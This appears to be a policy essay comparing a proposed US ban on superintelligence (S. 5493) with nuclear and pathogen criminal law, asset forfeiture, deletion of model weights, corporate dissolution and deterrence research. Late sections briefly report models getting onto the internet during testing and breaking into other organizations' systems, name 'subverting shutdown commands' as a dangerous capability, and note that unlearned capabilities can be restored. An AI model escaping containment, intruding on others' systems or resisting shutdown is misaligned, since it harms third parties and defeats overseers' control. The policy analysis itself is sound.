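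Under section 2272 of the U.S. Code, a person who willfully breaks either rule faces up to 10 years in prison, and the same maximum applies to attempts and conspiracies. If the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, the maximum is life.

Nobody can get a license for a private atomic bomb. Section 2122 forbids anyone outside the government's program to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, or to make or possess one, and it covers Americans who do so abroad. The sentence ranges from 25 years to life. Until 2004, the maximum was 10 years, the same as for running an unlicensed reactor, unless the person had the intent that raised the maximum to life.

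Section 831 of the federal criminal code, *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials*, covers people who handle nuclear material without lawful authority in a way that causes or is likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence is 20 years in most cases and life if someone dies. Section 832, *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*, sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a "foreign terrorist power" with a nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction program. The code defines that term as a designated terrorist organization or a state sponsor of terrorism.

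| Conduct | Mental element | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Having a reactor or plutonium without a license | Willfulness | Up to 10 years |
| The same, to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Willfulness and that intent | Up to life |
| Breaking other rules in the Atomic Energy Act | Willfulness | Up to 2 years, or 20 with the same intent |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons program | Willful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
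| Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Violating S. 5493 | Intent or recklessness | Up to 20 years, in some cases |

Sanders and Casar describe their bill's 20-year maximum sentence as similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That is wrong for someone who develops a weapon in the United States, because that crime carries a minimum of 25 years. The comparison is accurate for someone who helps a terrorist group with its weapons program, because section 832 also sets a 20-year maximum.

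In other respects the bill is harsher than nuclear law. It punishes recklessness, whereas the nuclear offenses in the table all require at least knowledge. A company that trained an advanced model without the charter that Stan describes would be more like an unlicensed reactor operator than a bomb maker. If its engineers faced the full 20 years, their maximum sentence would be twice that for running an unlicensed reactor. Someone who thinks superintelligence is as dangerous as an atomic bomb could therefore cite nuclear law to support a longer sentence than the bill sets for knowingly building superintelligence, but should accept a shorter one for training without a charter.

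### Pathogens on a list

Until 2002, Americans needed no federal registration to own most dangerous germs. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud for giving the supplier false information, and he received probation. In 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of listed germs. It made unregistered possession a crime in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists in autumn 2001, killing five people.

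The government now keeps a list of several dozen "select agents", germs and toxins that could do severe harm, such as Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory must register before it keeps one, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The rules also set thresholds, so a laboratory head may keep small amounts of some toxins without registering.

Under section 175b of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison. The same maximum applies to transferring one to someone the supplier knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. The maximum rises to 10 years for a "restricted person", a category that includes fugitives, people with felony convictions, and citizens of state sponsors of terrorism who are not permanent US residents. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone meant to use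 the agent as a weapon.

Section 175c creates a separate crime for the smallpox virus. Doctors eradicated the disease in the 1970s, and only two official repositories still hold the virus. Anyone who knowingly makes or possesses it without the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services faces 25 years to life in prison, the same sentencing range as for an atomic weapon.

Under Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, whoever occupies the premises must notify the Home Secretary before keeping a listed pathogen or toxin there. The police can demand the names of people with access to it, and the Home Secretary can bar a particular person from access, subject to appeal to a special commission. An occupier who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse faces up to five years in prison. The same act sets a maximum sentence of life in prison, with no minimum, for developing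 a nuclear weapon.

### Two drafting mistakes

In February 2017 William Christopher Gibbs drove himself to a hospital in Georgia after apparently trying to make ricin and getting some on himself. The police found ricin in his car, and prosecutors charged him with unregistered possession. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) explains that a judge dismissed the case in 2018 because of a faulty cross-reference. The statute defined select agents by citing two sections of the federal regulations, but in 2005 the health department had reorganized those regulations and moved ricin to a section the statute didn't cite.

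The section that the statute failed to cite also listed Ebola virus and plague bacteria, so the crime of unregistered possession did not cover them either until Congress corrected the citation in 2019. An AI statute that punished training above "the limit in section 12 of the regulations" could fail in the same way. It should refer to the regulator's current compute limit by name, regardless of where the regulator publishes it.

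The smallpox law has a different flaw because it does not define "derivative." It covers any derivative of the main smallpox virus that contains more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. Harmless relatives, including the virus in the smallpox vaccine, are also more than 85 percent identical to smallpox, and virologists could not agree on whether they counted as derivatives. A federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended repealing the section in 2006, and the Justice Department concluded in 2008 that it did not cover naturally occurring relatives. Drafters of an AI law could easily make the same mistake by setting an exact number of operations for a model and its "derivatives" without defining the term. It would then be unclear whether the law covered a model that another company trained on the first model's answers.

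### Few prosecutions, and an unlucky plague researcher

Prosecutors rarely use these laws. There seems to be no reported conviction for running a nuclear reactor without a license. Most of the known nuclear cases involve people who sold knowledge or material to foreigners, or thought they had.

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, offered to help build a nuclear weapon for an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. His 2010 indictment included conspiracy to develop an atomic weapon, which carries the 25-year minimum. Prosecutors dropped that charge when he pleaded guilty to others, such as communicating secret weapons data, and he received five years. Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho recruited American experts to help a Chinese state-owned company with reactor technology without the Energy Department's permission. He faced up to life in prison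 for intending to help China, but pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received two years in 2017. In both cases, the threat of a severe sentence mainly strengthened the prosecutors' position in plea negotiations.

Court statistics are not much help. TRAC, a group that compiles federal court records, reports 12 convictions in the 2025 fiscal year on its page for section 831, *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials*. That is surprisingly many for a crime that rarely makes the news, so the figure may include cases that were mainly about something else. Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors described as a leader of a Japanese crime syndicate, pleaded guilty that year to trafficking nuclear material from Myanmar.

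Convictions for unregistered possession of pathogens are also hard to find. The Congressional Budget Office expected the 2019 correction to affect "relatively few additional cases", according to the House Judiciary Committee. Thirteen years passed before a prosecution failed because of the faulty citation, which also suggests that prosecutors seldom needed the section.

Thomas Butler, the best-known defendant in the field, was a respected scientist who studied plague at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing, and dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock. Butler then signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later said he did not know what had happened to them and that the agents had pressed him to sign.

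Prosecutors charged Butler with 69 counts. The jury acquitted him of the accusations that had caused the alarm, including lying to the FBI about the vials and smuggling plague samples into the country from Tanzania. It convicted him of three counts for sending a package of samples back to Tanzania without the required permit and with a misleading label. The other 44 convictions were for fraud and theft involving drug company payments that prosecutors said should have gone to the university. He served two years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Butler* (2005).

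Butler's supporters thought the government had added the financial charges to pressure him because its plague case was weak. The government would reply that a jury found him guilty of them. Either way, Butler reported a possible safety problem himself and investigators then went through years of his business records, which could reasonably worry an AI researcher. An AI law that depends on researchers reporting lost weights or a miscounted run should explicitly protect honest reports, though it can't promise to ignore unrelated fraud.

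Regulators have dealt with most violations by laboratories without prosecuting anyone. Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the university's research on all select agents, and in 2008 the university paid a $1 million penalty. For an institution that depends on research grants, the suspension may have hurt more than the penalty. An AI regulator would have similar power over any company that needs a license for its next model.

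### Did the rules drive scientists away?

Some laboratories gave up dangerous germs. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, partly to avoid paying to guard it. Scientists predicted that many more would leave the field once possession became a crime.

Dias and colleagues tested this prediction in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010). They counted publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium not on the select agent list, for comparison. After 2002, more authors published more papers on the two listed germs, and more institutions worked together. But authors came and went faster than in *Klebsiella* research, and each million dollars of American research funding produced a fifth to half as many papers as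 before.

Federal spending on biodefense rose steeply after the anthrax letters, which complicates both findings. The new money could have attracted enough scientists to hide how many the rules drove away. It could also explain part of the fall in papers per dollar, since some of it paid for work that yields few papers, such as vaccine development. The study is therefore good evidence that research did not collapse, but weaker evidence of how much the rules hindered it.

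AI companies have far more money than microbiology laboratories and could absorb such costs more easily. University groups could not, and unless Congress acted, they would get no surge of federal funding to offset the costs. This is another reason to set the licensing threshold well above the scale at which universities train models.

### The warning in *Bond*

The chemical weapons case against Carol Anne Bond shows what can happen when a weapons statute covers too much. She was sentenced to six years before the Supreme Court threw out her convictions. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that, read literally, the statute would make a parent who thought about poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

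In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court reasoned that ordinary people would not call what Bond did chemical warfare, and that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to make local assaults, which states normally handle, federal crimes. Justice Scalia agreed that her conviction should not stand, but he thought the text plainly covered her conduct and would have held that Congress had no power to go that far. He complained that the majority had made a broad law "broad and unintelligible", because nobody could now tell which poisonings it covered.

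Scalia's complaint should worry drafters most. When judges narrow an overbroad statute to spare one sympathetic defendant, they may make it unclear for everyone else. A year later a federal appeals court upheld the chemical weapons conviction of Martin Kimber, who had put mercury in food at a hospital cafeteria in Albany. The judges thought his crime was different enough from Bond's, but he could hardly have worked out from the statute where the line was.

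A court might use *Bond*'s first argument to exclude a poker program from the "precursor" ban in S. 5493, since nobody would call such a program a step toward superintelligence. The second argument would be little help to a company that trains a large model, because states have no long tradition of policing such work and the federal government has an obvious interest in it. So drafters shouldn't count on judges to narrow the ban for ordinary commercial models.

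### Five differences from AI

| | Nuclear material | Pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Radiation, large plants, amounts that inspectors can weigh | Almost none; a few cells can grow into a culture | Large clusters while training, then a file |
| List of dangerous items | Stable | Official list that changes slowly | None |
| Copying | Impossible | Possible with skill and a laboratory | Almost free |
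| Commercial use | Large, but in a few licensed industries | Small | Very large and spread across the economy |
| Expertise | Began in government | Universities and government laboratories | Mostly companies |

Before and during training, AI resembles nuclear work because clusters are large, use a lot of electricity, and contain chips that an inspector can count. Once the run is over, the weights are more like a pathogen, because one missing copy can become many. Pathogen inventories never fully solved this problem. Nobody established what happened to Butler's 30 vials, which were much easier to lose than the uranium for a bomb because they weighed far less. A crime aimed at training can therefore borrow from nuclear law, while a crime of possessing weights would have the same weaknesses as pathogen law, and worse ones if the model is already public.

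Plutonium remains the same substance, so its owner does not have to wonder whether it has suddenly become illegal. The list of controlled pathogens is less stable, but a laboratory can still check whether a pathogen it holds is listed. Legislators cannot list a frontier model by name before someone trains it. The nearest substitute is a compute limit, which needs revision as algorithms improve.

Copying has already made pathogen law harder to enforce. In 2002, researchers in New York announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Section 175c covers this method by making it a crime to "synthesize" smallpox virus. Copying model weights is easier because it takes a single command, not the skilled team still needed to make a virus.

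The commercial use of large clusters matters mainly for penalties. Congress was able to set a 25-year minimum sentence for smallpox offenses because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own the virus. But large clusters are ordinary business property, and a person who breaks a training rule will often have been doing much the same work legally shortly before. A mandatory minimum would prevent judges from taking that into account.

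The US government has less expertise of its own in AI than in nuclear weapons, which matters for enforcement. It built the first atomic bombs, so it has always had its own nuclear scientists. It could also keep bomb designs secret, though not perfectly. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. AI researchers have published most of the basic methods in their field, and the leading companies employ many of the people who understand the rest. In an AI case, a prosecutor may therefore have to choose an expert witness from among the defendant's competitors or former employees.

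### What an AI law could copy

Site registration transfers best to AI, because a large computing cluster is at least as easy to find and inspect as a laboratory freezer. Britain's rule would be a good model, since it makes one identifiable occupier responsible for notifying the government and doesn't punish an occupier who has a reasonable excuse for failing to do so.

Personal licensing would also work. A nuclear power plant needs a license, and each person who operates the reactor's controls must also pass an examination and hold a license. An AI law could require a licensed individual to approve the start of any run above the limit and any extension. This would help with proof, because the licensed person would have to know the size of the run and check the company's authorization. It would also spare junior engineers who had relied on that approval from criminal liability.

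However, copying the pathogen law's list of restricted persons would be unwise. The list bars an Iranian doctoral student in the United States from working with anthrax, even in a registered laboratory and with no sign of bad intent. The AI industry depends much more on foreign researchers than anthrax research does, and many of them could take their skills to another country. Individual background checks would be fairer, but they would not catch everyone either. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorized access to the spores. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. For AI, requiring two licensed people to approve a run or a transfer of weights would give some protection against a dishonest insider.

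The graded penalties would also transfer well to AI offenses. Nuclear law reserves its longest sentences for bombs and for people who want to harm the country, and pathogen law sets five years for unregistered possession of most select agents. A similar AI law might set five to ten years for unlicensed training alone, and more for anyone who intended to cause mass harm or arm a hostile state. The recklessness standard in S. 5493 has no equivalent in the main nuclear and pathogen offenses, so its supporters would have to defend it with other examples.

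An AI law could also borrow the injunction, which sends nobody to prison. A court can issue one to prevent a violation of the Atomic Energy Act, according to FindLaw's copy of an Energy Department rule. A training run can last for months, so a regulator who discovers one early would have time to ask a judge to stop it. The regulator would need to show only that a violation was likely, and could leave proof of what each person knew for a later trial.

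## What should happen to the chips, data centers, model weights and company?

An injunction can stop a training run, but the developer still has the partly trained weights and a cluster it could use to start another run. If the run has finished, the weights may be more dangerous than anyone the court could imprison. A judge therefore also needs the power to decide who gets the hardware, whether anyone may keep the model, and whether to dissolve the company.

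### How forfeiture works

Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted person's sentence. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself and doesn't need to convict anyone.

A civil forfeiture case often starts when a judge finds probable cause to link the property to a crime and issues a seizure warrant. If the property is worth more than $500,000, as any frontier cluster is, the government normally has to file a complaint in court. Owners then get at least 35 days to file a claim. Under 18 U.S.C. 983, the government must show that the property is more likely than not forfeitable. If it argues that someone used the property to commit the crime, it must also show a "substantial connection" between the two. Owners can still win by proving that they didn't know about the crime, or that they did everything reasonable to stop it once they found out. If they lose, the government takes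 title and can sell, keep or destroy the property.

In a criminal case, prosecutors give notice in the indictment that they want the property, and a judge can freeze it before trial. After a conviction, the judge or jury decides whether the property is linked to the crime. The forfeiture order covers only the defendant's own interest, so other people have 30 days to show that the property was theirs or that they later bought it in good faith. If prosecutors convict an engineer but not her employer, they can't use criminal forfeiture to take the employer's chips.

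Both kinds of forfeiture need an underlying crime, and unlicensed training isn't one yet. Three existing provisions could still apply to a developer who broke some other law:

- Section 981 of the federal criminal code allows civil forfeiture of the proceeds of many crimes, including investor fraud, and of property involved in money laundering.
- Section 982 makes forfeiture part of the sentence for money laundering, computer hacking and some other crimes. A separate statute lets prosecutors use the longer list in section 981 in criminal cases too.
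- The Export Control Reform Act covers the illegally exported items, any property used to commit the violation, and the gross proceeds.

| Asset | Sections 981 and 982, if the developer defrauded investors | Export Control Reform Act, if someone smuggled the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, if the investors' money paid for them | Yes, if they are still within reach of US authorities |
| Data center | The share that the investors' money paid for | Only if someone used it for the smuggling |
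| Weights | Arguably, as something the money produced | Probably not |
| Company | Shares bought with the money | Not the company itself |

The export provision already works well for chips. In December 2025, prosecutors in Houston announced that they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from an alleged smuggling network. The provision works poorly for model weights, because the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would drop a new rule controlling the export of some weights. A developer who buys chips legally and trains without permission would forfeit nothing under any of these provisions, so a new offense needs its own forfeiture clause.

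### Selling, reassigning or destroying the chips

AI chips lose value quickly as faster ones come out, and a contested case can take years. Federal courts can order a sale before the case ends if the property is deteriorating or costs too much to keep. The court then holds the money and gives it to whoever wins. Selling seized chips would usually be better than storing them, provided that only registered or licensed buyers could bid, because an open auction might supply another unlicensed developer.

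The government could also reassign the chips to public research. Either way, the regulator shouldn't keep the money or the hardware. Federal law enforcement agencies get much of their forfeiture income back through special funds, and critics have long argued that this gives them a reason to pursue valuable property instead of serious crimes. An AI regulator could face the same incentive, since one frontier cluster could be worth more than its annual budget.

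Destroying the chips makes sense only if the danger is that so much computing power exists at all. Even Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who propose a treaty to prevent human extinction, would keep existing chips in use under monitoring, with inspectors on site at first and tamper-resistant controls on the chips later. They concede that this leaves little time to react if a country breaks the agreement, whereas a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept that risk so that people can keep the benefits of today's AI. If monitored chips are acceptable under such a treaty, a court dealing with one unlicensed run will rarely need to destroy any.

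### A data center with a landlord and other customers

A data center building is legally harder to seize than the chips inside it. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the government must normally give the owner notice and a hearing before it seizes real estate, because real estate can't be moved.

The Constitution gives little protection to an innocent owner whose property is used in a crime. Tina Bennis owned a car jointly with her husband, who used it to have sex with a prostitute in Detroit. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed the state to take the car without paying her for her half, although she had known nothing about it. In 2000, Congress added an innocent-owner defense to most federal civil forfeiture. A landlord who learns of an illegal training run can protect his building by telling the police and trying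 to revoke the tenant's permission to use it, but he would probably lose the defense if he kept supplying power so he could collect the rent.

Lenders have the same defense, because the statute counts a recorded security interest as ownership. If a cluster worth $5 billion secures a $3 billion loan from an innocent bank, the government can take at most the remaining $2 billion.

Lawful customers have less protection. When the United States shut down the file-sharing company Megaupload in 2012, the company was renting more than 1,000 servers from a hosting firm in Virginia. Prosecutors copied what they needed and released the servers, but Megaupload's assets were frozen and nobody was paying for the servers. The hosting firm said storing them cost $9,000 a day. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high school sports in Ohio, had kept his videos on Megaupload and spent years asking the court to return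 them.

If a shared AI data center were shut down, thousands of customers, including hospitals, could lose access to their data, as Goodwin did. A court should therefore stop the illegal run without shutting down the whole site. It could appoint a receiver to operate the data center, let other customers continue using it, and set a deadline for them to move their data if the government wins.

### Deleting the weights

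Federal criminal forfeiture law defines property to include intangible things, so model weights probably qualify. But taking ownership of the weights doesn't delete anyone else's copy, so a forfeiture order has to require deletion, and someone has to check that the company obeyed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most experience with making companies delete models. Everalbum, a photo app, had used some of its customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with those pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 Rite Aid, a drugstore chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to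 delete its own models and to tell outside companies to delete theirs.

These orders depend heavily on the company's word. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and send the FTC a statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC can demand records and sue over a false statement, but the orders don't require an outside expert to search for copies. A sworn statement may be enough when a company has little reason to cheat. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new model that didn't use the photos. A developer with an illegal frontier model might have spent $100 million on it and be unable to get permission for a replacement, so its sworn statement would be much weaker evidence of deletion.

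No inspection can prove that a copy of the model weights doesn't exist. A regulator can make secret copies less likely by setting rules before training, such as requiring a log of every transfer. It could also require the developer to store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key in a tamper-resistant device. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless, but it wouldn't affect copies that someone had already decrypted.

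An AI statute that required the deletion of every model derived "in whole or in part" from an illegal model would be too broad. It would cover a later model trained partly on the illegal model's answers, even if that model belonged to a stranger who had found the answers online. The duty to delete derived models should apply only to the offender and anyone who knew where the material came from.

Deleting the weights too early could ruin the trial. If the offense depends on compute, the prosecutor can prove it from logs, and the model may not be needed as evidence. If it depends on what the model can do, the weights are the main evidence, and the defense will want to run its own tests. Under American law, child sexual abuse images stay in the custody of the government or the court, and the defense examines them at a government facility without taking a copy. The same arrangement could work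 for weights, but the facility would need enough chips to run the model and no connection to the internet. The court should keep one sealed copy until the last appeal is over. S. 5493 forbids possession, so it would need an exception for that copy.

Under the September 3 summary from Sanders and Casar, the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but only the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Removal is much less reliable than destruction. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested methods for making a language model forget facts. By retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts, they recovered 88 percent of its original accuracy on the others. A company that seemed to remove a model's hacking skills but kept the weights might be able to restore those skills in an afternoon.

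A system capable enough to meet the bill's definition could be hard to destroy because it might get onto the internet first. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got onto the internet during testing and broke into other organizations' systems. The agency should disconnect the cluster before anyone deletes any files.

The MIRI draft is more lenient toward existing models. People could keep using models trained before the agreement, even those above its limits, and only further training would be restricted. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before it produces a model that is dangerous merely to run, because governments would have to control the use of such a model as well, which is more invasive. The exemption for old models would make inspection harder, because inspectors would have to tell lawful old models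 from illegal new ones, and both are just files of numbers. A register of digital fingerprints would identify the old models, but owners would have to register every update, because even a small one changes the fingerprint.

### One-tenth of a $5 billion cluster

Suppose a company owns a data center with 100,000 chips, worth $5 billion in total. Over a year, one-tenth of its computing goes to an unlicensed run, and the rest serves lawful customers. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, that tenth amounts to about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Renting the same computing at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $175 million.

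How much the government can take depends first on how many of its chips the company used. If it trained the model on 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a year, a forfeiture clause for property used in the offense would probably cover only about $500 million of hardware. If it trained the same model on all 100,000 chips for five weeks, the clause could cover the whole $5 billion.

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids excessive fines, also limits forfeiture. Richard Austin sold two grams of cocaine from his body shop, and the government sued to take the shop and his mobile home. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the ban on excessive fines covers civil forfeiture that is at least partly a punishment.

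Five years later, in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court held that a forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the offense. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it to repay a debt. The Court ruled by five votes to four that taking all of it would fail the test, because he had only failed to file a report, he was not the kind of criminal the law was aimed at, he had done little harm, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

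*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) extended the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines to the states. Tyson Timbs had sold a small amount of heroin, and Indiana seized his $42,000 Land Rover, worth more than four times the maximum fine for his crime. The ruling would matter if California or New York made unlicensed training a crime. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban protects companies, but Colorado's supreme court held in 2019 that it does.

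A prosecutor who wanted the whole cluster forfeited would argue that the company, unlike Bajakajian, is the kind of offender the law was written for. She would add that the crime put the whole public at risk, and that losing only $175 million would amount to paying a fee for committing the crime. Letting the company keep the cluster would also allow it to offend again.

The company would answer that $5 billion reflects the size of its data center, not the seriousness of what it did. A competitor that did the same training run over four months on 30,000 chips would lose only $1.5 billion. The usual federal maximum fine for a corporate felony is $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater, so the forfeiture would far exceed the fine unless the illegal model was worth billions. Nine-tenths of the cluster's work was also lawful, and customers could bear much of the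 cost.

A court would probably reduce the forfeiture for a company that could have obtained a license but didn't wait for one. It would be more likely to approve taking everything from a front company that built the cluster in secret to exceed an absolute cap. Congress could make the outcome more predictable by requiring forfeiture of the model and any profit from it in every case. It could require forfeiture of the whole cluster only if most of the cluster's work was illegal or the owner had been convicted before. To prevent a repeat, the court could put the cluster under monitoring, which costs the owner much less than losing it.

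### Dissolving the company

S. 5493 would also allow what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk defines this as forced dissolution, which cancels a company's charter and permanently ends its business. Sanders and Casar do not explain in their September 3 summary how it would work or what would happen to the company's assets. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) describes dissolution by a court as the maximum sanction for companies and contrasts it with a fine that a company can treat as a cost of doing business.

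American states charter companies and have long been able to revoke those charters. Delaware's Court of Chancery can do so for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Judges use such powers cautiously. New York's Attorney General sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, accusing its leaders of spending its money on themselves. In 2022 a judge dismissed the dissolution claims because the state could address the harm by less drastic means, such as making the leaders repay the money.

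Under the federal racketeering statute, a court can dissolve an enterprise while "making due provision for the rights of innocent persons". The federal sentencing guidelines call for a fine high enough to take all the net assets of an organization that operated primarily for a criminal purpose. France similarly lets a criminal court dissolve a company only if its founders created it to commit the crime, or if it was diverted from its purpose to do so. Under either the guidelines' test or the French one, a front company set up for one illegal run could be wound up, but a large AI company that did one illegal run but has many lawful products could not.

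Banking law is the closest parallel, because S. 5493 would require advanced AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. If a national bank is convicted of money laundering, its regulator must hold a hearing on whether to end its charter. The regulator considers what senior executives knew, whether the bank cooperated, and whether the local community would lose banking services. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. It kept its charter, but it and its affiliates paid about $3 billion, and the regulator capped the assets of its American retail banks. An AI regulator could similarly cap a company's computing power, which would restrict the dangerous activity without closing the business.

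Dissolution also punishes the wrong people. When a solvent company dissolves, it sells its assets, pays its creditors and gives what is left to its shareholders. Unless the court also orders forfeiture, the owners of a valuable AI company could receive billions, while employees lose their jobs and customers lose a service they may depend on. A competitor could buy the chips and hire the research team within weeks.

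A dissolved company is also hard to bring back if the conviction turns out to be wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States when a jury convicted it of obstruction of justice in 2002 over the shredding of Enron documents. The firm gave up auditing public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, when only about 200 employees were left.

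An AI statute should reserve dissolution for companies that exist mainly to violate it, and should delay any dissolution order until appeals are over. The agency should finish destroying the weights before the dissolution takes effect, because it will need the company's engineers to find the copies, and they are much easier to question while they still work there.

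## Would prison terms deter, and are they justified when fines are available?

Confiscating a company's property or shutting the company down usually hurts its shareholders more than the executives who ordered the illegal training run, while prison terms punish those executives directly. But fines are cheaper to enforce and do less damage when a court gets a case wrong, so a legislature needs some reason to think fines would fail before it authorizes prison terms.

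### When a company can afford the fine

A rich company may treat a fine as one more expense. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill on AI testing, would impose a minimum fine of $365 million for a full year of violations. Fortune, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reported that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, and the fine would be about half a percent of that. If breaking the law put the company several months ahead of its competitors, the fine would probably not deter it.

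A legislature can fix that by raising the amount. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would cost the same company about $2 billion, and the 10 percent in ControlAI's bill would cost it $6.8 billion. Whether a fine deters depends on how it compares with the gain, after allowing for the chance of getting caught. Suppose an illegal run would bring in $2 billion of profit. If the regulator has a 50 percent chance of discovering it, any fine above $4 billion makes the run unprofitable on average. If the chance is 10 percent, the fine has to exceed $20 billion. Few companies could pay that, and a startup that has spent all its investors' money on chips couldn't pay either sum.

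Even a large fine on a company may not affect the person who decided to break the law, because the shareholders bear it and the chief executive may have left with her bonus by then. If an executive is fined personally, the company can find ways to compensate her, but she has to serve a prison term herself. Only a few people can order a frontier training run, and most of them have a lot to lose, so the threat of prison may deter them.

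Supporters also argue that the harm might be irreversible. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call. No company could pay for that much damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter it enough. This is a good reason to act before the harm occurs, but a civil court can also do that by ordering the training run to stop. Criminal law is most useful against people who would ignore or evade such an order, because it allows arrest and extradition.

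Casar defends binding rules on the grounds that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is mostly right, but it supports regulation in general rather than prison terms in particular. Aviation and medicine also have binding rules, and their regulators handle most violations without sending anyone to prison.

### The critics' objections

Schlangen objects in *Reason* that S. 5493 punishes what a system might do instead of harm it has done. This objection also applies to fines, though it is more serious for prison because a court can refund a fine but not time served.

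Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls many of the worst risks of AI speculative and its benefits already tangible. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), he also warns that China would keep developing advanced AI if the United States stopped. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a similar prediction about the proposed halt to data center construction, in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026). Both men object to the United States holding back alone, and that objection would apply equally if the only penalty were a fine. The sponsors' partial answer is that their bill would require the government to seek international agreements, though Congress can't make China sign one.

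The threat of prison does give individual researchers an extra reason to leave the country or avoid a subject. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long made this objection to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it a crime to sell tools for breaking copy protection. In 2001 FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at a hacker conference. His employer sold software that removed restrictions from electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the employer. But within weeks of the arrest, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken a video encryption system and would not publish the details, for fear of American law.

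Hardly any researchers come near 10^26 operations, so a limit set there would frighten few of them. Many more would fear the list of "precursor" traits in S. 5493, because someone who studies how models deceive people could end up possessing a deceptive model.

Employees may also keep quiet about mistakes if reporting one could send them or a colleague to prison. Aviation groups, including the Flight Safety Foundation, made this argument in a 2006 joint resolution against prosecuting people for accidents. They wanted investigators to get honest accounts from pilots and engineers, but they made exceptions for sabotage, willful misconduct and the worst recklessness. An AI law with similar exceptions would still cover an executive who knowingly ran an unlicensed project, but not an engineer who miscounted a training run's operations and admitted it.

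### What the evidence on deterrence shows

Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University reviews the research in *Deterrence* and concludes that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. He rejects most older studies of imprisonment, partly because they could not separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment, and relies on five that he finds convincing.

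Three of the five studies found no effect from harsher punishment. Richmond, Virginia, began sending people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were far longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared the city's gun homicide rate with that of similar cities and saw no apparent difference. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending when young people in Florida turned 18 and faced adult penalties, but any drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men, whose estimates of their risk of jail for stealing a car rose by about 5 percentage points when they reached the age for adult courts. She found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

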